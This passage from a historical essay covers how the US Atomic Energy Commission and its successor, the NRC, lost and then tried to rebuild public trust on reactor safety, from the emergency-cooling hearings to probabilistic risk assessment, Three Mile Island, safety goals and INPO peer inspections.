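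Haas writes that the credentials and shared tests of validity that give an expert community its authority also limit outsiders' influence on the debate. He also cites other scholars who warn that relying on a single discipline can lead to bad decisions. The history of radiation dose limits supports their warning, since geneticists, not radiologists, challenged the "tolerance dose".

### What should happen when the doors open?

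The three accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when outsiders get the information. Haas gives little reason to expect a change if the experts still agree, since a community that already advises a government tends to keep that role until a crisis casts doubt on its advice. Balogh's history suggests that outsiders' access to the information matters less than whether they have their own experts to interpret it. Baumgartner and Jones expect new facts to have little effect while people still accept the old image, and a large effect once they stop accepting it.

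Secrecy was clearly not the only thing keeping the public away. Congress came close to testing this with its 1957 reforms, which provided for public hearings. According to Wellock, the industry and its supporters in office welcomed hearings because they thought more information would reassure people. But access did not guarantee public attention. More than a decade later, the AEC gave the public thirty days to ask for a hearing on the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, and the press ignored the notice. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts that Daniel Ford, a critic of the plant, wrote to the Boston newspapers, and the only result was a short article in the *Globe* that left out the deadline.

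Public disagreement among experts should weaken their lead more. Haas expects politicians to decide the issue on political grounds when the specialists split into factions. According to Balogh, each side can then find experts to support it. Baumgartner and Jones would expect opponents to take the dispute to whichever institution is most receptive. The most important disagreement began inside the system in the mid-1960s, when the Safeguards Committee concluded that a meltdown in one of the new, larger reactors might release radioactive material despite the containment.

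## Why did American experts lose control of the debate?

The trouble began when utilities planned much larger reactors. In 1965 Commonwealth Edison planned a second reactor at Dresden, Illinois, that would produce 715 megawatts of electricity, far more than any the AEC had licensed. A year later Consolidated Edison planned a 916-megawatt reactor at Indian Point, with three times the output of its existing reactor there. A larger core gives off more decay heat after shutdown, but manufacturers did not enlarge their containments in proportion. Walker explains that this reduced the margin of safety, because a containment needs volume to absorb heat and pressure.

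The Safeguards Committee worried first about the pressure vessel. In November 1965 it told Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, that a vessel could conceivably burst and break the containment. The AEC released the letter with its own statement attached, which it had never done before. One industry representative complained about the committee: "We always have to prove-they can just think, opine." The AEC drew up stricter criteria for making and inspecting vessels, and by 1968 the committee was largely satisfied.

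A meltdown was harder to deal with. The main defence against one was the emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps and pipes that was supposed to spray or flood the core with water if a large pipe broke. If the system failed in a large plant, the melted fuel might go through the reactor vessel and the concrete floor into the ground, a path that engineers called the "China syndrome". The fuel might also cause a steam or chemical explosion that cracked the building.

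Reviewers could now rely on the containment only if the core did not melt, so the safety of a large reactor depended on its emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale.

### The letter and the task force

In the summer of 1966, the committee asked General Electric and Westinghouse how their new reactors would handle a melted core. Neither had a good answer. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel but did not rely on it. Both companies improved their emergency cooling instead. The committee approved the two plants and drafted a letter urging the AEC to develop reactors that could withstand a meltdown even without emergency cooling. The committee wanted this work well advanced within two years.

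On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. Some people already opposed the new Indian Point reactor, and Seaborg feared that the letter would harm the industry. He offered to set up a task force, and the committee agreed, although some members protested that they had approved the plants on the understanding that the letter would go out.

William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the task force, and six of its twelve members came from industry. The AEC wanted a report in two months but got one after a year, in October 1967. The report was the first official public admission that an accident might breach containment. If the largest pipe broke and emergency cooling failed, melted fuel could get through within hours or days. The task force thought existing cooling systems were good enough to prevent this. The committee most wanted research on designs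 that could survive a meltdown, but the task force recommended only a small effort. The AEC published the report with a press release that left out its findings, and withdrew its document number, which made copies harder to get.

The AEC planned to check emergency cooling in a small test reactor in Idaho. It had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by 1970 it did not expect the main tests until late 1974. The AEC had changed the purpose of the tests, and its contractor had managed the project badly. Spending on safety research for ordinary reactors also fell, from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, while the AEC gave a growing share of its safety budget to breeder reactors. Federal budget officials asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe.

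### Ravenswood and Bodega Bay

Local opponents had already fought two proposed reactors. Consolidated Edison applied to build one at Ravenswood, across the East River from Manhattan, but withdrew in January 1964 after residents protested. In California, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company chose a site at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault. Opponents there first wanted to save a scenic headland and then raised the danger of earthquakes.

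The AEC's experts disagreed about Bodega Bay. The Safeguards Committee issued its report on 20 October 1964, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS 1964 Letter Reports*, and was willing to accept the plant. The AEC's regulatory staff opposed it, partly because nobody could test the company's design for resisting earthquake damage. The committee was irritated and argued that engineers had to rely on "the laws of physics" when they could not run a test. The company gave up the site that autumn. Both fights were mainly about whether a reactor belonged in a particular place, so the industry could choose another site.

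### Gofman and Tamplin

The dispute over radiation was about every reactor in the country. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, ran an AEC-funded research programme on radiation and health at the Livermore laboratory in California. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, worked for him. In 1969 Tamplin examined a claim by Ernest Sternglass, a physicist in Pittsburgh, that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants. Tamplin put the number at 4,000 at most. The AEC welcomed the rebuttal but objected to Tamplin's own estimate. John Totter, its head of biology and medicine, urged him to save the estimate for a technical journal, but Tamplin refused.

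That October, Gofman and Tamplin announced that if everyone in the United States received the permitted average of 0.17 rem a year, there would be 17,000 more cases of cancer annually. Their risk estimate looks reasonable today. Two hundred million people at 0.17 rem each would receive 34 million person-rem, which would cause 17,000 deaths at the modern estimate of 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem.

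The weak point in Gofman and Tamplin's calculation was the dose. The limit applied at a plant's boundary, and the AEC saw no way for the whole country to receive anything like it. Theos Thompson, an AEC commissioner, estimated that releases from all existing and planned plants would cause less than one extra case a year. Both calculations could be right, because Gofman and Tamplin used the dose the rules allowed, while Thompson used what the plants would release. At a hearing, Representative Craig Hosmer, who supported nuclear power, asked Thompson why the AEC could not lower the limit if plants stayed so far below it, and did not get a satisfactory answer.

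The AEC's own regulatory staff wanted to lower the radiation limit. Gofman and Tamplin had asked for a tenfold cut, and the staff was privately proposing larger ones. The commissioners agreed in February 1970 to include much lower figures as design goals. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee, then threatened to stop supporting the AEC in Congress. The AEC dropped the figures and told plants to keep releases "as low as practicable".

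Meanwhile, the argument became hostile. Gofman told an audience that there was "not a shred of honesty" in any AEC official. Livermore moved eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff to other work. The AEC blamed budget cuts, but Walker concludes that the reassignments were retaliation, even though he finds Gofman and Tamplin's cancer estimates implausible.

In June 1971 the AEC proposed designing plants so that a person at the boundary would receive no more than about 5 millirem a year, one hundredth of the existing limit for an individual. Holifield objected again, but this time the AEC went ahead. The AEC got little credit for the change. Tamplin called it "a step in the right direction", but Gofman dismissed it because the old limit remained in force.

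### What the small-scale tests showed

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests of emergency cooling on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break.

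The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. It had one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests could not show that a real system would fail, but the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the computer programs that the AEC and the manufacturers used to judge real systems.

Oak Ridge also found problems with the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. Tubes that swell can block the water flowing between them. If the tubes shatter, the core may collapse into a heap that water cannot cool. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive below 2,700°F. Oak Ridge found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Some of its tubes also swelled by more than 100 percent, while industry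 tests had suggested a maximum of 60 percent.

The AEC tried to keep all this to itself while a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer, studied the problem. At first it did not even tell the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* reported the failed tests on its front page on 26 May 1971. Less than a month later, the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling without waiting for Hanauer's final report. Walker thinks it did so mainly for political reasons, to reassure its licensing boards, prepare for hearings in Congress and protect President Nixon's plans for the breeder reactor.

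In July the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published its own report. The group argued that emergency cooling was "likely to fail", a stronger claim than the tests supported. NBC and CBS covered the report on the evening news.

### The hearings

Opponents of individual plants began to raise the issue of emergency cooling in licensing cases. To avoid repeating the argument at every plant, the AEC opened a national proceeding on 30 November 1971, a date given in a later court ruling on Justia. A coalition of environmental groups joined it as the Consolidated National Intervenors. Their lawyer was Myron Cherry, and their main technical questioner was Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a young economist who had never studied physics at college.

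The intervenors could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. But when they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released most of the internal memos they wanted. The AEC did not let the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards appear for questioning, but the committee later answered the intervenors' written questions under oath (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972).

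The sessions began in January 1972, and the transcript had passed 19,000 pages by August. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* takes the intervenors' side, but it quotes the transcript and the memos at length. The most damaging testimony came from the AEC's own people:

- Morris Rosen ran the AEC branch that analysed how safety systems would perform, and Robert Colmar was his deputy. In June 1971 they had warned in a memo that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling well enough for it to be "a clear basis for licensing". Colmar told the hearing that the interim criteria were "a triumph of hope over reason" and that some reduction in reactor power was desirable until there was more experimental evidence. By then the AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory job.
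- Norman Lauben served on Hanauer's task force. Cherry asked whether any member present could not personally support the official testimony, and Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable in the computer programs was 20 percent lower, some systems that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown. Hanauer disagreed, but admitted that Lauben understood the subject better than he did.
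- P. L. Rittenhouse had worked on the Oak Ridge fuel tests, which the AEC stopped funding in June 1971. His written testimony was bland. Under questioning, he said that many colleagues shared his doubts about the criteria, and read out 28 names.
- William Cottrell, who ran Oak Ridge's nuclear safety programme, was one of the 28. He had told the AEC in a letter that he and his colleagues were "not certain" the criteria would ensure effective cooling. One of his superiors had tried to get the letter back by calling it a draft.
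- Curtis Haire managed safety research at the Idaho site. He testified that the office of Milton Shaw, the AEC's head of reactor development, edited the site's reports to avoid questions from the public. Haire later lost his post, though officials denied that this was a punishment.

Shaw did not help the AEC's case. He defended the editing by saying that reports should contain facts, not speculation. But when Ford asked which documents he had consulted for his own written testimony, he could not remember any.

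This testimony showed that the AEC had overstated how much its experts agreed, but not that most of them thought the reactors were unsafe. Rittenhouse listed people with reservations and did not claim that they all wanted the same remedy. Walker adds that other cooling experiments had gone well, that the AEC assumed very severe accidents, and that engineers eventually resolved the main questions.

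### How outsiders used the disagreement

Ford's colleague Henry Kendall was a physicist at MIT, not a reactor engineer. He later admitted that when the group wrote its first report, he was unsure of some of the most basic differences between the two main types of reactor. But the AEC had to show that emergency cooling would work, so he and Ford only had to find a weak step in its argument and did not need to match its knowledge.

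They also got help from the AEC's laboratories. In November 1971, they visited Oak Ridge with James MacKenzie, another physicist in the group, and found that the scientists there shared many of their doubts. Kendall had calculated from Oak Ridge's data that about 85 percent of the fuel rods might swell enough to block most of the water channels around them. He asked whether he was using the data properly. Donald Trauger, an associate director of the laboratory, reported to Shaw that Kendall was, within the limits of the data's accuracy. After the hearings began, more documents arrived in unmarked envelopes.

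When Kendall and Ford themselves testified, Kendall faced nearly two weeks of cross-examination. A Westinghouse lawyer asked sarcastically whether anyone knew more than he did about any aspect of emergency cooling. Kendall replied that the people at Oak Ridge knew plenty and that the trouble was "that they are not heard". Balogh's history suggests that outsiders need their own experts to challenge an agency, but the Union of Concerned Scientists made considerable progress by giving the AEC's experts a place to speak.

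### The final criteria

The AEC's commissioners issued the final criteria on 28 December 1973, largely as their regulatory staff had proposed. The NRC later kept the main limits, a peak temperature of 2,200°F and 17 percent oxidation.

| Calculated result of an accident | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final criteria, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point of the fuel tubes | 2,300°F | 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) |
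| Oxidation of the tubes | No figure, but they had to cool before turning brittle | No more than 17 percent of the wall thickness at any point |
| Reaction with water or steam | No more than 1 percent of the tube metal | No more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the metal around the fuel reacted |

The temperature and oxidation limits were meant to keep the tubes from shattering, and the hydrogen limit reduced the danger of fire or explosion. These limits applied to calculated results, so they were only as reliable as the computer programs that produced those results, which is why Kendall called the staff's changes largely "cosmetic". Most of the manufacturers had wanted weaker criteria than the interim ones.

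In its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted the staff's proposal but asked for better cooling systems as well as better calculations. It also wanted companies to keep less of their technical information secret.

The intervenors had little effect on licensing. In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still going on, the AEC told its local boards to set the cooling issue aside and proceed with seventeen plants. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued over twenty plants (Environmental Law Reporter, *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). An appeals court rejected their case two years later (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. NRC*, 1975).

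They had more effect on the AEC. In May 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on the safety of ordinary reactors away from Shaw, and a few weeks later demanded his resignation.

### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

By then the AEC had also lost an important case in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC read this duty narrowly. Its licensing boards considered effects other than radiation, such as the hot water that plants discharged, only if somebody raised them.

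Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged these rules. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh environmental costs and benefits itself in every case, even if nobody objected and another agency had already approved the discharges. The AEC did not appeal and had to revise its reviews of dozens of plants. Ten years earlier, in the Detroit case, the Supreme Court had left the AEC to judge reactor safety for itself. The Calvert Cliffs court took away much of the AEC's freedom to choose which questions it would consider, though it did not rule on reactor safety either.

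Critics had wanted to separate promotion from regulation since the 1950s, and in 1973 the AEC itself asked for this. The oil crisis that began that autumn added another reason for the split, because the government wanted one agency to run research on every source of energy. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. About 6,300 AEC employees went to the new Energy Research and Development Administration and about 2,000 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Because the energy crisis helped cause the split, the law is only partial evidence that the critics had won the argument over safety.

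### Why did trust collapse?

The new technical facts gave critics something to argue about, but they do not explain why experts lost control of the debate when they did. Anyone could read in the 1967 task force report that a meltdown might breach containment. But according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, citizen groups could not find a respectable technical basis for their fear of a catastrophe until they heard about the Idaho tests in 1971.

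Concealment explains the timing better. The *Post* reported both the failed tests and the AEC's silence about them. In Walker's view, the agency turned a "worrisome technical question" into "a public relations disaster" because it tried to reassure people before it had worked out how serious the problem was.

The conflict of interest helps explain why the AEC behaved this way. Its regulators had to weigh each safety improvement against its commitment to nuclear power, and its leaders cared more about the breeder reactor than about testing the reactors that utilities were already building. But the AEC was not always lax. Its staff wanted tighter radiation limits than its critics had first asked for, and an elected politician blocked those limits in 1970. The Safeguards Committee had no duty to promote nuclear power, yet it agreed to hold back its 1966 letter, partly because it worried about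 its standing with the industry.

Americans were also losing faith in government and technology in general. The Vietnam War was going badly, and in 1969 there was a huge oil spill off Santa Barbara and public hearings on the pesticide DDT. Walker thinks Gofman's insults might have discredited him in calmer times. This distrust explains why the public was ready to listen, but not why the scientists at Oak Ridge had doubts, since they were worried about missing data.

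Concealment was the easiest of these causes for the AEC to avoid, because it could have published the test results. It could not have reversed the growth in reactor size or ended the war.

### Would openness have helped?

There is some evidence that the AEC could have kept control of the debate. It published its grim accident study in 1957 and kept most of the public's trust, though few people were paying attention then. Walker thinks the AEC might have stopped the criticism from growing if it had tightened its radiation limits promptly.

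In *The Nuclear Industry's Record of Public Engagement* (2022), from a National Academies workshop, NRC historian Thomas Wellock describes how trust fell after the AEC had to admit that a disaster was possible. He also thinks public hearings have generally failed to build trust in nuclear power, because the public often felt silenced and the industry resented debating technical matters with unqualified outsiders. At the same workshop, Alison Macfarlane of the University of British Columbia argued that open discussion is essential to winning public support. She cited Canada, where the government has asked people for ideas about nuclear waste before deciding what to do.

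Wellock's evidence is mostly about admissions the AEC made under pressure and hearings it held after people had begun to distrust it, so it is less useful for judging what would have happened if the AEC had volunteered the bad news. The best opportunity was probably in September 1966, when the Safeguards Committee had its letter ready and most of the large reactors were still being planned. Publishing the letter would have slowed some licences and given opponents of Indian Point a strong argument. It would also have started a public debate about meltdowns five years earlier, and the experts could not have kept that debate to themselves, since they disagreed about what to do. But people would have heard about the problem from the experts who found it instead of from a newspaper.

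## What replaced trust in experts after 1975?

When the NRC took over the AEC's reactor licensing and about 2,000 of its staff, the public no longer trusted experts on their word alone. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, described to the National Academies workshop how the industry and its regulators tried to regain public confidence. Around 1970, "trust the experts" gave way to "trust the numbers", and officials began to compare the risks of reactors with those of everyday activities such as flying. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry turned to "earning trust" by running its plants well for long enough to build up a record.

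By the mid-1970s, before it was clear whether either strategy would work, opponents had largely given up on federal officials and were lobbying state and local ones or campaigning for referendums. Utilities abandoned many planned plants.

In May 2025, after Wellock gave this account, President Trump tried an approach that was not in Wellock's sequence. Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules, including some based on a radiation model the agency had recently defended.

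### How to calculate an accident

Planning around the maximum credible accident ignored likelihood and drew attention away from small mishaps that might end just as badly. Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to account for both likelihood and small mishaps, using two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. At the first branch, emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, and the core melts. At the second, the containment fails in 1 meltdown out of 10. (These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Multiplying along each path gives the yearly chance of each outcome:

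- The pipe breaks and the cooling works: 99 in 100,000.
- The core melts and the containment holds: 9 in a million.
- The core melts and the containment fails: 1 in a million.

Pipes break too rarely for anyone to observe how often emergency cooling fails, so analysts estimate it with a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back to its causes. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which could cool the core alone, and one power supply that feeds both. The system fails if both pumps fail or the power fails. If each pump fails 1 time in 20, independently of the other, both fail 1 time in 400. If the power fails 3 times in 400, the system fails about 4 times in 400, or 1 in 100.

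This only works if the pumps are independent. If a careless technician disables both at once 1 time in 100, the system's failure rate doubles. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor.

### One chance in five billion

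The AEC commissioned the first full study of this kind in 1972, from a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its number, WASH-1400. The team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to a country with 100 reactors.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that means about one meltdown every 200 years. The team expected most meltdowns to kill few people or nobody, and put the average American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion. The summary compared this with 1 in 4,000 for road accidents and 1 in 100,000 for air travel. The pessimistic illustration in the 1957 accident study gave a risk of death a hundred times higher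 than the team's estimate.

Rasmussen's team's more useful but less noticed finding was that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the sudden rupture of the largest pipe. The hearings on emergency cooling had concentrated on that kind of rupture.

In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study. The group reported in September 1978 that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more, especially to decide which hazards deserved attention. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the margins of error were "greatly understated". It also called the summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall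 risk estimate reliable.

According to Wellock, the comparisons had not persuaded the public even before the Lewis review. The review made matters worse, because the NRC had to disown the numbers it had asked people to trust.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

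Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators concluded from one instrument that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. About half the core melted.

The containment held. The two million people living nearby received an average of about 1 millirem each, or 2,000 person-rem in total. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that dose would cause one cancer death.

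The accident combined a small leak with human error, which supported Rasmussen's method better than his reputation at the time would suggest. It also showed how little the industry had used the finding. The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

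President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not interfered with it. It criticised the operators' training and faulted the NRC for concentrating on large breaks rather than smaller, more likely ones.

### How safe did the NRC want reactors to be?

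In 1960 the Safeguards Committee suggested a limit on the total radiation dose from an accident, but the AEC left it out of the siting rule. After Three Mile Island, the NRC returned to the question of how much risk the public should bear. It held workshops, tried out a draft for two years and issued its safety goals in August 1986.

The goals start from the principle that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby. The commissioners took this to mean no more than 0.1 percent. For sudden deaths, the calculation goes like this:

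- In the 1980s, about 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents of all kinds each year.
- A tenth of a percent of that is 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million.
- So for the average person living within a mile of the plant, the yearly chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 1 in 2 million.

A second goal sets the same 0.1 percent limit on added cancer deaths among people within ten miles of the plant. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so the plant should add no more than 2 deaths per million people a year.

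A plant's designers cannot measure a risk of 1 in 2 million, so the NRC uses two benchmarks that are easier to calculate. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000. At that second limit, if a release killed 1 in 20 people within a mile, each person's risk would be 1 in 2 million, which is the goal.

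The arithmetic is simple, but the 0.1 percent is a judgement about what people should have to accept, which in Weinberg's terms is a question of value. The commissioners at least stated that judgement openly as a number, which Failla's subcommittee had not been able to do in 1948. They also issued the goals as a policy statement, so a plant does not lose its licence for missing a goal.

The goals address only the average individual's risk, so a reactor with fifty thousand neighbours can pass as easily as one with fifty. They also count deaths but not lost homes. At the National Academies workshop, the historian Spencer Weart said that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused no radiation deaths but forced thousands of people to evacuate. An accident like that would barely count against either goal.

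### Predictions and actual meltdowns

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about a quarter of them in the United States. Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would predict about one meltdown in that time. The actual number depends on which accidents one counts.

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Fukushima (2011) | 3 | About 1 in 7,000 |
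| Reactors in those accidents, three of them at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same five, plus partial fuel melting near Detroit (1966) and at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |
| American reactors cooled by ordinary water | 1 | About 1 in 5,000 |

All four rates are higher than Rasmussen's and exceed the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000. They count against the calculations, but less strongly than they seem to. If the true rate for American plants were 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years would still be 22 percent. At the same rate worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8 percent.

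The three core meltdowns at Fukushima were hardly independent, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment, and Rasmussen had studied nothing like it. But excluding every reactor that differs from those in the study can easily make any prediction look good.

Fukushima was the more serious blow to the method. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electrical grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Analysts had known about this kind of common-cause failure for decades, but they still underestimated the wave. Truthout's *How Fukushima Challenged a Core Tenet of US Nuclear Safety* describes a safety expert named Lam, who served on a panel that monitors the Diablo Canyon plant in California. He had been "a firm believer" in probabilistic risk assessment, according to a critic of the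 plant, but changed his mind after Fukushima. Lam wrote that nobody should again dismiss extreme accidents based on "seemingly valid analysis".

### Can the numbers bear the weight?

John Downer and M. V. Ramana go further in *Empires Built on Sand* (2020), arguing that reactor safety assessments can't justify regulators' confidence in them, however carefully the analysts work. To show that a meltdown is a one-in-a-million event, an analyst has to know that the list of possible causes is complete, that the model treats shared failures correctly, that the operators will behave roughly as expected and that the real plant matches the drawings. A mistake about any of these is far more likely than one in a million, so the chance that the assessment is wrong can be much larger than the meltdown probability it gives.

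At the National Academies workshop, Ramana said that the parts of a nuclear plant interact in so many ways that it is hard to identify every path to an accident, let alone guard against them all.

Aviation, which Downer discusses at length in *Rational Accidents* (2024), also claims very low accident rates. Aircraft makers change their designs gradually, and airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so engineers find out quickly whether their estimates were right. Reactor engineers have only a few hundred machines to learn from, of many different designs. Westinghouse puts the chance of core damage in its AP1000 at around 1 in 2 million per year. With the two AP1000s now running in the United States, it would take about a million years to expect one case of core damage at that rate.

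Defenders of risk assessment reply that finding a plant's weak points was always more valuable than estimating its total risk. In the Surry analysis, Rasmussen's team found that if certain valves between the high-pressure reactor system and low-pressure piping outside the containment failed, the core could melt and its radioactive contents could bypass the containment building. Regular testing of the valves greatly reduces that danger. The finding was useful whether the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. In 1988 the NRC told every plant to look for its own weak points in a similar way, and many owners changed equipment or procedures as a result.

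Wellock's history, *Safe Enough?*, gives the method much of the credit for making plants safer and more efficient. In a LessWrong *Book Review*, the reviewer admits to being biased in favour of that argument but isn't sure how much to believe it, and wonders whether it attributes too much power to "a bunch of shaky numbers".

The defenders are right about the valves. But in replying this way they give up the claim that regulators made in the 1970s, and they do not justify the safety goals, which are about totals. The list of weak points also omits any failure that nobody has thought of, just as the total does.

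The NRC has nevertheless come to rely more on risk totals. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, a licensing route for new kinds of reactor that takes their calculated risk into account. On its *Summary of the Nuclear Bills* page, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, welcomes draft guidance that offers applicants three ways to choose their risk measures. This flexibility makes sense for designs that differ greatly, but these designs also have the least operating experience to check the calculations against.

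### Inspection by colleagues

Kemeny's commission had urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and police them. The utilities had already begun to organise, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company with a nuclear plant joined. One of INPO's jobs was to pass on news of mishaps, so that other plants would learn of incidents like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

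INPO mainly inspects plants. About every two years, a team of around twenty people spends about two weeks at each one. Some are INPO staff and others are on loan from rival utilities, so a maintenance manager from one company may watch another company's mechanics repair a pump. The team observes the control room, tests crews on a simulator and interviews managers. It then lists what needs to improve and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

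The NRC mainly checks whether a plant obeys the rules, but INPO also judges how well people run it. The NRC found it difficult to judge management itself. Wellock (2021), in *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment*, writes that perhaps no other nuclear regulator has been so supportive of research on management and safety, or so cautious about applying it. The commentary *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) suggests that the NRC has been cautious partly because the industry is a formidable opponent of regulation it considers "intrusive". Plant managers were willing to hear criticism of their leadership from someone who ran a reactor, though they would have fought it from a federal inspector.

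INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees studied why utilities obey it anyway. The title comes from the industry's view after 1979 that a bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all the companies, so each had a stake in how the others behaved. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president told the chief executives each plant's grade, and Rees found that they hated to look bad in front of their peers. Utilities also had a financial reason to comply, because the industry's mutual insurer took INPO's grades into account when it set premiums.

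Rees also found that the pressure needed backing, as Peach Bottom shows. INPO had complained about the plant's management for years and got little response. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board of directors, blaming the company's leadership, and the chief executive and the president both left. Rasmussen's team had calculated the plant's meltdown risk twelve years earlier, but it is hard to see how a fault tree could have accounted for operators sleeping on duty.

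### Did it work?

American plants improved. The average reactor shut down automatically because of a problem about seven times a year in 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Plants' output rose from under 60 percent of their maximum to about 90 percent.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every plant belonged to it, which left no comparison group. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators were gaining experience, and companies had a financial reason to run their plants well. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman studied reactors that utilities sold to companies competing in open electricity markets. She found that safety mostly did not get worse and may have improved on some measures, although some people had feared that the new owners would cut corners. A reactor earns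 nothing while it is shut down, so improving safety was compatible with making a profit more often than critics expected.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The leak had gone on for years. The owner had put off a full inspection to keep the plant running, and neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's had caught the damage.

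After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a body modelled on INPO. It warned that the oil industry was different, because its companies compete directly, guard their technical secrets and use more varied equipment. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another. Simpson and colleagues, who draw lessons from INPO for AI companies, count industry bodies among the keys to better safety in nuclear power.

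INPO earned the trust of utilities, but that did not guarantee the public's. It keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak freely. In the 1980s a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for its copies of INPO reports. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. The AEC's staff had used a similar argument about frankness to keep the Detroit letter from the governor of Michigan. The argument is stronger for INPO because the NRC publishes its own inspections, but residents still cannot find out what grade INPO gave their local plant.

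The NRC went about "earning trust" more publicly, by adopting five "Principles of Good Regulation": independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability. Efficiency and independence soon came into conflict.

### Executive Order 14300

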